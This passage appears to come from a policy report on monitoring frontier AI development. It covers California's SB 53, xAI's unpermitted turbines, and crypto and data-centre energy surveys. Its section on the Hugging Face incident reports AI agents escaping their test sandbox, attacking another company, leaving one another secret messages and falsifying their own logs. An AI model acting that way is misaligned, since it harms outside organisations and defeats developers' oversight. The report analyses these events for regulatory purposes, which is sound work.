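In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. SB 53 was the compromise, and it became weaker as it moved through the Legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying. According to a California Assembly analysis,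 an earlier version included annual third-party audits, which the final law omits. The opponents listed by the Senate are business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and none is an AI developer.

The California case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything known about the federal testing centre. Companies' representatives openly sought a weaker law, and the Legislature then passed one. People still dispute whether the stricter version would have served the public better. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, and someone could hold that view without being influenced by lobbyists.

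### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, along with the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a report on its capabilities and safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, then accused the company of breaking the law.

The complaint, as Fortune (2026) described it on 10 February, was based on OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk, but The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing the model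 without the safeguards could be a violation.

OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without help. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the report released with the model.

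OpenAI may be right about what it intended. But a law that holds companies to their own wording gives them a reason to write vaguely. The law also excuses a company's statements about compliance if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and vague wording makes this defence easier. If regulators accept a clarification published on the day of release, outsiders can learn less from the framework about what the company will do.

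There doesn't seem to have been a public ruling on the complaint. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, still said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. Mandatory publication did let an outside group find a possible violation within days by comparing two public documents, but only because OpenAI had released the model.

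### Whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents built on OpenAI's models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most people would expect a law about critical safety incidents to cover such an attack.

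Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this was a plausible reading. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

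Arnold and Llerena found the evidence of deception unclear, because public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the opposite view, that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena, since it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The two considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

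The case for reporting became stronger in late August, when METR published an independent investigation which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deceiving the developer. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before METR published, but in September a Cal OES spokesperson still defended a narrow reading. One could also argue that the incident met the risk condition, because the condition refers to risk rather than harm, and a successful, unsupervised attack on another company shows a higher risk of a much worse one. A court might accept this, but the company had a respectable argument for not reporting.

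A mandatory report might not have told officials much. If OpenAI discovered its role on 21 July, the day it disclosed that role, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August. The report would have needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI had already published more than that. Arnold and Llerena want rules that also cover how long detection took, what earlier warnings the company had and how it plans to restart testing. They also want officials to have powers to investigate further.

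The attack also changed OpenAI's position. The company had opposed SB 53 but now wanted to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. This would extend the law to the period before release, when the summer's incidents happened. Developers would still do the monitoring themselves, and the published proposal doesn't give Cal OES a way to check it.

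### How the authorities found out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI informed the public five days later. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish when it first did so or how much it told them.

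Other incidents reached the public by different routes:

| Event in 2026 | How the public learned of it | Who outside the company could have evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters reports it in early September | The website's operator |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face discloses it on 16 July, OpenAI its own role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
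| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI discloses it on 20 July | GitHub |
| Anthropic's models enter three outside organisations' systems | Anthropic discloses it in July | The three organisations |
| OpenAI pauses some internal work on its Astra model | OpenAI announces it in August | Perhaps a cloud provider |

The German case is the most worrying of these for a system that relies on self-reporting, because at least three months passed and a news agency made the connection. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either, according to Mission Local.

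OpenAI gave independent investigators access, but on its own terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They produced valuable evidence about the agents' behaviour but much less about what the company knew and when.

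Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. The inquiry announced by California Attorney General Rob Bonta is the most promising official one because he may be able to compel answers that the outside investigators agreed not to seek, but it began only after the attack became public.

### Pauses that nobody can check

When OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident on 20 July, it also said it had paused the model responsible. In August, it said it had paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model with advanced hacking abilities, until stronger security controls were in place (Fortune, 2026).

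There is no particular reason to think these statements were false. A pause is expensive, and employees would notice if it never happened. But the company decided what to pause, announced it, and would judge when the controls were strong enough to resume. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state about any of these decisions, and it gives Cal OES no routine way to confirm them.

Electricity records would not help much. If OpenAI stopped a run and gave the chips to other researchers, the total power draw might not change. A fast power meter could show that the rhythm of a training run had stopped in one building, but not whether the run had moved to another. To confirm a pause, an inspector would need the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips, and an independent record to compare them with.

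The law does provide one indirect safeguard by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A false claim to have paused a dangerous model could well violate this rule. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect that the claim was false, most likely from an employee.

### New York's law and the argument over federal control

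SB 53 has already influenced other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the attack on Hugging Face was arguably not reportable under those laws either. The common definition makes compliance easier for companies, but it also means that a second or third state report would add little, because all three definitions exclude the same incidents.

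*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears that too many rules will slow development. Replacing state laws with federal ones is called pre-emption. SB 53 itself pre-empts local laws by barring Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, evidently because the state's legislators saw the appeal of a single set of rules.

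The best argument for federal control is that states lack capacity. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. Two positions at Cal OES support their point. Ro Khanna, one of the California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he had no regrets and wanted a federal AI safety institute with regulatory powers. The argument for uniformity is weaker for now because the three state laws share much of their text.

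Opponents of pre-emption can reply that there is no comprehensive federal AI law to replace state laws. If Congress displaced SB 53 without a substitute, neither Cal OES nor any federal agency would receive the reports it requires. Ziosi adds that California's experience can provide evidence for a federal policy. ARI rejects the compromise of making SB 53 the national standard, because the law's lack of verification would then apply nationwide. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

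SB 53 contains a way to avoid much of this conflict. Cal OES may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer can then comply with the federal rule instead. A federal law could also require notice of a large training run before it begins, which none of SB 53's documents provides. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal would have required this notice.

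## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

The US federal government, the European Union and California have all written rules about AI models, but local officials deal with developers earlier, over land, power and pollution. Officials in Memphis, Tennessee, negotiated in private for months over what became one of the world's largest AI training sites. On 5 June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced that Elon Musk's company xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. xAI planned to use it to train its chatbot, Grok.

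The site, later named Colossus 1, was therefore never a secret. Yet xAI ran dozens of gas turbines there without air permits, and it was environmental lawyers, not officials, who established how many. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI.

### Turbines without permits

Shortly after the announcement, xAI began installing natural gas turbines to generate electricity. Residents noticed them, and on 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, for any permits it had for the site. The department found none. These dates come from the center's detailed chronology, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Its lawyers later sued the company, so the chronology is probably more reliable on dates than on officials' motives.

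On 26 August the lawyers wrote to the department. Their *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) lists four turbines of 16 MW and at least 14 smaller ones, reportedly of 2.5 MW each:

4 × 16 + 14 × 2.5 = 99 MW.

They argued that at least the four large turbines needed permits before installation, even if they were temporary. Together the turbines could emit about 130 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source.

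An official looking for AI training could have used the same figures to estimate the site's computing power. At 1.4 kW per chip, 99 MW can power about 71,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 41 days. This estimate is rough, because xAI also took electricity from the grid and may have kept some turbines in reserve, but it would have been a good reason to ask what the company planned to train.

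xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The next month it released Grok-3, which passed 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's count and which xAI had presumably trained at least partly in Memphis. The county didn't decide on the permit until July.

### Counting turbines from the air

In April 2025 the lawyers obtained aerial photographs of the site with help from SouthWings, which arranges flights for conservation groups. The photographs showed 35 turbines, more than twice the number in xAI's application. In *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, the Southern Environmental Law Center argued that so many turbines required a "major source permit", which large polluters need.

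Days later, Memphis mayor Paul Young said only 15 of the turbines were running. He was repeating what xAI had told him, according to HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*. An idle turbine looks much like a running one in an ordinary photograph, so the lawyers arranged another flight with a thermal camera. They reported more than 30 turbines in operation, and HackSignal gives the number as 33.

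The images come from one side of a legal dispute, and a single flight can't show how often each turbine ran. xAI may have been testing some of them that day. Still, the images were much better evidence than the mayor's figure, which came from the company. The Health Department could presumably have checked that figure without an aircraft by sending an inspector to the site to count the running turbines.

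### The exemption for temporary equipment

Local officials said an exemption let xAI run the turbines for up to 364 days without a permit. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied in June 2025 that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Exempting temporary equipment has a sensible purpose, since a hospital that brings in a generator after a storm shouldn't have to wait months for a permit. But under the county's reading, a company could complete three training runs of 100 days each before it had to apply for one. During that time, an agency that relied on permit files to find large computing sites would have no file on the company's site.

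Supporters of xAI had economic as well as legal arguments. xAI said it was investing billions of dollars in Memphis, paying millions in local taxes and creating hundreds of jobs, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. It also promised equipment to reduce the turbines' emissions.

On 2 July 2025 the Health Department approved 15 turbines. According to the Tri-State Defender, the department said xAI had met all applicable federal, state and local environmental rules. The Greater Memphis Chamber described the turbines as emergency backup power and credited the approval to Memphis's "business-friendly regulatory environment".

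The permit covered 15 turbines, but Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, reported that images showed 24 at the site. xAI eventually removed 20 of the original 35 and kept the 15 with permits. The lawyers say the removal followed their notice on 17 June that they intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The approaching permit decision may also have contributed.

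The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's air pollution board against both the permit and the department's tolerance of the earlier turbines. The board heard seven hours of arguments in December 2025. Several members expressed serious concerns, but the board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. It therefore did not rule on whether the county had interpreted the law correctly.

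In January 2026, about nineteen months after xAI announced the project, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standards for new turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones need permits.

### What the authorities in Memphis knew

Responsibility for the site was divided:

| Authority | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby County Health Department | The lawyers' count from August 2024, and xAI's application from January 2025 | Investigate, and grant or refuse an air permit |
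| City of Memphis | xAI's claim that 15 turbines were running | Question the company and decide how to spend its local taxes |
| Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the utility | How much electricity xAI took from the grid | Set up and meter the grid connection |
| EPA | A petition from the lawyers by June 2025 | Set national standards and enforce the Clean Air Act |

The utility was in a good position to notice an unusually large customer, especially since xAI was spending $35 million on a power substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant for the site. But an electricity meter at the grid connection doesn't record power that a customer generates for itself, so a regulator that relied on the utility's electricity records would have underestimated the site's power use. Gas sales records might have shown the rest, since whoever supplied the turbines' fuel presumably metered it.

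The city also had money at stake. In August 2025 its council voted to spend a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI on the communities closest to the company's facilities. This is a reasonable way to compensate people who live near a power plant, but it gives the city another reason to want the plant to stay.

### Across the border in Mississippi

xAI was already building a second data centre, Colossus 2, in south Memphis. In May 2025 the lawyers obtained documents about a possible plan for 40 to 90 turbines there, as the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reports. On 16 July, the day of the appeal against the Memphis permit, xAI's affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line. Its turbines now supply Colossus 2.

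The move brought in another regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. That same month, the department wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and it told the company that they didn't need air permits. The turbines are less portable than the department's description suggests. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

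The public learned about the turbines after the state did. In November 2025 neighbours began to complain about noise, which the lawyers call the first public sign that turbines were running in Southaven without permits. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, the NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI and MZX Tech installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025. Their combined capacity was at least 495 MW, according to the complaint as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). That is more than half of the 946 MW that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2.

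The number grew to 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and to 69 by the end of July. Floodlight, a news organisation, also repeated the Memphis method with a drone. Its thermal footage confirmed that more than a dozen turbines were running without permits, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Floodlight.

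Mississippi's regulators knew what kind of machines xAI was using and had decided that the law didn't require a permit. More staff or better sensors wouldn't have changed this decision. The permit file in Southaven was empty because the regulator hadn't asked for an application, not because the company had hidden something.

### Washington takes xAI's side

On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the NAACP's case and to dismiss the case. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, the department said the lawsuit threatened national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting. Mississippi governor Tate Reeves also urged intervention, citing "vital state and national interests".

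This is a clear example of a government treating an AI company as a national champion. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models. The two decisions concerned different matters, but they suggest that how the government treats a developer may depend partly on which company it is. They don't establish capture, since the Pentagon's reliance on Grok could explain the Justice Department's position without improper influence.

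The department also made a more ordinary legal argument, that permitting was Mississippi's job and the state had "decided no permit was required", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. That was hard to reconcile with the EPA's statement five months earlier. But the main dispute was whether the federal government could end a citizens' lawsuit on its own.

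On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown denied the Trump administration's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Clean Air Act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). She also considered the national-security concerns irrelevant to the case.

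On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. The company had argued that its turbines were exempt as mobile sources, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that such citizens' lawsuits were unconstitutional. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The ruling removed a central part of xAI's defence, but the company could still appeal, and the court had not yet decided whether to order the turbines to stop while the case continued.

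The state regulator answered that it wasn't a party to the case and wasn't bound by the ruling. It promised to ensure its policies complied with the law once the litigation was over.

By then it had agreed to a slower solution with the company. Under an order that xAI announced on 30 July, the company would start removing the 69 temporary turbines in August 2026 and finish by July 2027. A permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant will replace them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* (2026). The state had approved the permanent plant's 41 turbines in March, and later let some of the temporary ones run five months longer because the permanent ones were late.

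The NAACP and local groups had also challenged the March permit. The state's permit board upheld its own decision after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

### A data centre that started without its permits

Mississippi's regulators did miss construction that began without a permit in Southaven. State law requires a stormwater permit before building starts, to keep rain from washing debris and chemicals into rivers. During a meeting with MZX Tech in July 2026, officials realised that the company had already started building on about 30 acres, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Inspectors visited the next day. At one site, intended for a $20 billion data centre, work appeared to have begun around the start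 of the year, and the last construction stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

One of the largest construction projects in the state apparently went on for about six months before the department noticed that the permit was missing. The department had approved xAI's power plant in March, so its staff had good reason to know that the company was expanding in the area.

Once the department knew, it sent two notices of violation in August and said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. xAI's parent company told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, or 244 daily penalties. By comparison, Mississippi fined another company only $10,200 in 2025 for unauthorised construction on about 10 acres, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI hit with multi-million dollar fine*. The department's response counts against the idea that the state would never punish xAI. But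 $6.1 million is about 0.03% of the planned $20 billion investment, probably too little to make a company in a hurry wait for a permit.

Even a complete permit file might not have shown what the buildings were for. In March 2026 the company applied for a building permit for a four-storey, $659 million facility whose use it hadn't confirmed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). SpaceX gave investors more detail in its share prospectus, which described an expansion of Colossus 2, probably in the same facility, with at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors and more than 400 MW of computing power. In July Musk gave the number of processors in a social media post.

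### Non-disclosure agreements with local governments

Local officials often know more about a data centre than they are allowed to tell the public, because developers commonly ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*.

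Uphaus reports from the Fredericksburg area of Virginia, in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, that non-disclosure agreements often cover a project's size, its energy and water demand, and sometimes the developer's name. An outsider would need the size and energy demand to estimate how large a training run the site could support. Public bodies can also withhold such facts when journalists ask for them. A water authority in western Virginia released its contracts for a planned Google data centre but blacked out how much water the site would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

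Deanna Noël of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says xAI is one of the companies that use these agreements. The Virginia survey can't show whether officials in Memphis signed one, and their private negotiations with xAI don't prove that they did.

An official who signs a non-disclosure agreement can still know about a project. The agreement mainly keeps the information from residents, journalists and researchers, who might otherwise notice a mistake or an omission. It could also make a local official hesitate to tell a national agency, unless the agreement allows this or a law requires it.

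Officials have reasons to accept such terms. A developer may want to keep its plans from competitors or from landowners who would raise their prices, and a county that refuses may lose the project to a neighbour. Route Fifty's *Local governments race to attract data centers, often in spite of concerns* (2026) reports that research has shown tax revenue can tempt local governments to give up some regulation.

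The practice may be losing favour. According to Bisnow, Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using these agreements with local governments where it builds data centres. Legislators in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have proposed bans, though none had passed when the AI Now Institute wrote about them.

### Nobody had the job of asking about training

Shelby County's air-quality officials were responsible for controlling pollution, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to monitor AI. A turbine emits the same gases whether the chips it powers are training a model or answering customers' questions. The case is good evidence that permit records can lag months behind what a company has built. It is much weaker evidence about whether a regulator assigned to find training runs would have missed one, because no local office had that task.

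Local permits also wouldn't reliably identify the AI developer. In May 2026 xAI agreed to provide Anthropic with 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1, more than seven times what the example run of 10²⁶ operations needs. An official who found xAI's name on the air permit would have no reason to ask Anthropic about a training run there.

The information could still be useful if the county sent every application for more than 40 MW of on-site generation to a national office that could estimate the number of chips from the megawatts, and the FLOP from the chips. This would take the county almost no work, and it would give the national office a lead that didn't depend on the developer reporting its own training run. But the county would have to require the application before the turbines started, and the United States would need an office responsible for reading it.

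## Counting the electricity used by cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mining provides the closest precedent for a national office that looks for large computing sites. A mine is a building, or a row of containers, full of specialised computers that race to solve mathematical puzzles. The operator of the first computer to solve one adds the next block of transactions to a shared public ledger and receives new coins and fees. Bitcoin works this way, and its miners use so much electricity that officials in the United States and China have had reason to look for them.

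In the United States, the job of counting this electricity fell to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency. The EIA looked well placed to do it. Federal law lets the agency demand information on power use from any company engaged in "major energy consumption", according to Grist's *Bitcoin mining uses a lot of energy*.

### Two estimates of American mining

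EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, published on 1 February 2024, estimated the miners' share of national electricity demand in two ways. The first took the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's index of Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use and multiplied it by the American share of mining. The second added up the individual mines that the agency's staff had managed to find.

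| | From the worldwide total | From individual mines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 67 to 240 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 | 10,275 MW of capacity at 101 mines |
| Main assumption | 38% of Bitcoin mining is in the US | Mines run at 80% of capacity |
| American use per year | 25 to 91 TWh | About 70 TWh |
| Share of US demand (3,900 TWh) | 0.6% to 2.3% | About 1.8% |
| What it leaves out | Other mined currencies | 36 known mines without power figures, and all unknown ones |

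The top of the first range is nearly four times the bottom. The 38% share it used was also two years old, because the Cambridge figures by country ended in January 2022. The 80% in the second estimate came from what a few mines had told the agency, although that estimate looks more precise than the first.

Large mines weren't easy for the national statistical agency to count. The 101 mines had an average capacity of about 102 MW, more than twice the 40 MW needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Utilities presumably metered most of them, yet the agency found them through trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. Grist reports that data on the bigger mines are often in private contracts with local utilities, while smaller mines are often exempt from local permits and move frequently.

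The EIA had more success with power plants, which already report their output to it. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, after miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. These reports are useful because plants must file them whoever uses the power. But the agency needed press articles and company reports to connect the plants with mining, so the power data confirmed a lead from elsewhere.

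### The emergency survey of 2024

To replace these estimates with measurements, the EIA ordered miners to report their electricity use every month from February to July 2024. The survey covered 82 companies (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*).

A federal agency normally has to publish a draft of a new survey and invite comments before using it. On 24 January the EIA's administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, instead asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which approves federal forms, for an emergency clearance. OMB granted it two days later.

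Riot Platforms, a large Bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order, which delayed the deadline for answers by 14 days, according to Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024). The agency then suspended the survey. The two sides settled on 1 March. The government agreed to end the survey and destroy all the information it had collected, according to the Texas Blockchain Council's statement in Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration agree to discontinue* (2024). Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024) calls the settlement terms very favourable to the plaintiffs.

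The miners objected to the EIA's procedure. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance argued in *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al* that federal law requires an agency to show that skipping the normal process would prevent public harm, and that the EIA had failed to show this.

This was a fairly strong point, because Democratic members of Congress had been pressing for mandatory disclosure since July 2022, which gave the agency about eighteen months to run an ordinary consultation. In the EIA's defence, mining was growing fast and could affect the grid quickly. *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*, by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that favours disclosure, refers to several episodes in which mining had threatened grid stability and pushed up prices, but those also predated the emergency request.

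Their other main argument was confidentiality. The council's president, Lee Bratcher, objected that the government was demanding sensitive business information under threat of criminal penalties and promising to publish it. Earthjustice's *Texas bitcoin miners don't have to report energy usage yet* recounts that the plaintiffs told the court disclosure would harm them irreparably. Electricity is a mine's main running cost, so a competitor could learn a lot from a rival's figures. This is a good reason not to publish each company's answers, but a much weaker reason not to collect them, because the agency could have kept them secret.

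The plaintiffs also accused the agency of giving in to political pressure and disputed its authority to collect some of the information. The case settled before any court ruled on these claims, so it is unclear how a judge would have treated the same questions if the EIA had consulted the public beforehand.

OMB approved the mining survey on 26 January 2024, coincidentally the same day the Commerce Department issued its mandatory survey of AI developers, whose answers were confidential by law. The mining survey had legal force and support in Congress, and the agency had a list of companies to ask, but the survey produced no usable data. An AI regulator that waited until it was alarmed to improvise a demand for records could lose several months in the same way.

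### A slower start with data centres

After the settlement, the EIA planned to submit its mining survey for public comment. Its next large effort to measure computing, in 2026, covered data centres. Tristan Abbey, who had become administrator the previous September, told Reuters it was an attempt to understand a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into". Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* contrasts his phased approach with the rushed survey of 2024.

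The agency began on 25 March 2026 with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia with Washington, DC. The EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas, and it asked each to report on at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, the EIA (2026) said the questions covered annual electricity consumption, type of data centre, year of construction, floor area, cooling, servers, and any power generated on site. The question about on-site power would cover the kind of electricity missed in Memphis, where the grid meter didn't record what xAI's turbines produced.

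On 27 November the agency proposed a national version, Form EIA-872, for every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. That is enough power for only about 700 H100 chips, so the form would cover any site capable of a frontier training run. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking around nine hours. The public has until 26 January 2027 to comment, and the first survey would follow later that year. Abbey had told Warren that he planned a mandatory survey, but it is unclear from the notice whether companies will have to answer.

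Without such a survey, outsiders estimate data centres' electricity use in much the same way as the EIA did for the mines. A Harvard-led study found 403 very large American sites, confirmed them with satellite images, and multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed rate of use. It estimated that they used 82 TWh a year, or 1.8% of national consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The data ended in April 2025, before much of the latest construction, and the method can miss power generated on site.

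The new form seems designed to avoid the objections raised in 2024. The EIA tested its questions on volunteers, is inviting comments before it collects anything, and will publish only aggregate figures under a law that protects statistical answers. This should make companies more willing to respond and less likely to sue, but it also makes the answers much less useful for finding a training run. Information collected under that law is for statistics, so the EIA probably couldn't give one company's answers to an AI regulator that wanted to open a case.

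The answers would also arrive late. The 2027 survey collects figures for 2026, so a developer that started a 100-day run in January 2027 would not report the electricity until 2028, and only within the site's annual total.

A register of large customers might be more useful. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal requiring utilities to report customers that use 50 MW or more. If the report is right, utilities would supply the information, and a data centre's owner couldn't keep a site off the register by ignoring a form. But a separate 40 MW hall used for the example run would fall below the threshold.

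### What made companies answer in Texas

Texas officials surveyed data centres twice in 2026, with very different results. The state's Public Utility Commission asked companies about their water use, cooling, electricity demand and on-site power. Fewer than a third replied, according to *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026). The 28 companies that replied represented 92 facilities at various stages of development. Brad Buckley, a Republican state representative, said at a hearing in June that bad data makes for a bad study.

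Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit by ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid. ERCOT sent questions to 461 data centre projects, of which 247 were asking for at least 75 MW and the rest for 25 to 75 MW. This time the companies had a reason to respond, because the governor's order paused new grid connections for some large data centres until the audit was finished, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). By early December, 95% of the projects had responded.

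The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts companies and the second counts projects. Developers still waiting for a connection also have more reason to please the grid operator than those that already have power, which is the most likely explanation for the result. An agency that controls something a company needs can get answers without threatening a fine, but it has to ask first, because most of its leverage is gone once a data centre is connected.

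Before studying how much power a first group of large customers could receive, ERCOT also had to confirm that their projects were real, for example by checking leases, deeds and permits. Such checks guard against false answers better than a questionnaire alone, but they establish only that a developer can build on a site, not what it will do there.

Companies were far less willing to let the public see their answers. ERCOT asked for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates, but only six had shown any interest by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought worries about revealing exact locations might explain some of the reluctance, and offered to name only the county. It won't publish a list of the projects that refuse.

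A regulator doesn't need the answers to be public, but if they are secret, outsiders can't help check them. In Memphis, outsiders could challenge xAI's account because they could compare its permit application with aerial photographs. If ERCOT keeps a false answer confidential, someone who photographs the site won't know there is anything to correct.

### The first year of Europe's data centre register

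The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing demand to report each year on matters including energy, equipment and data traffic. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the data centre industry's European association.

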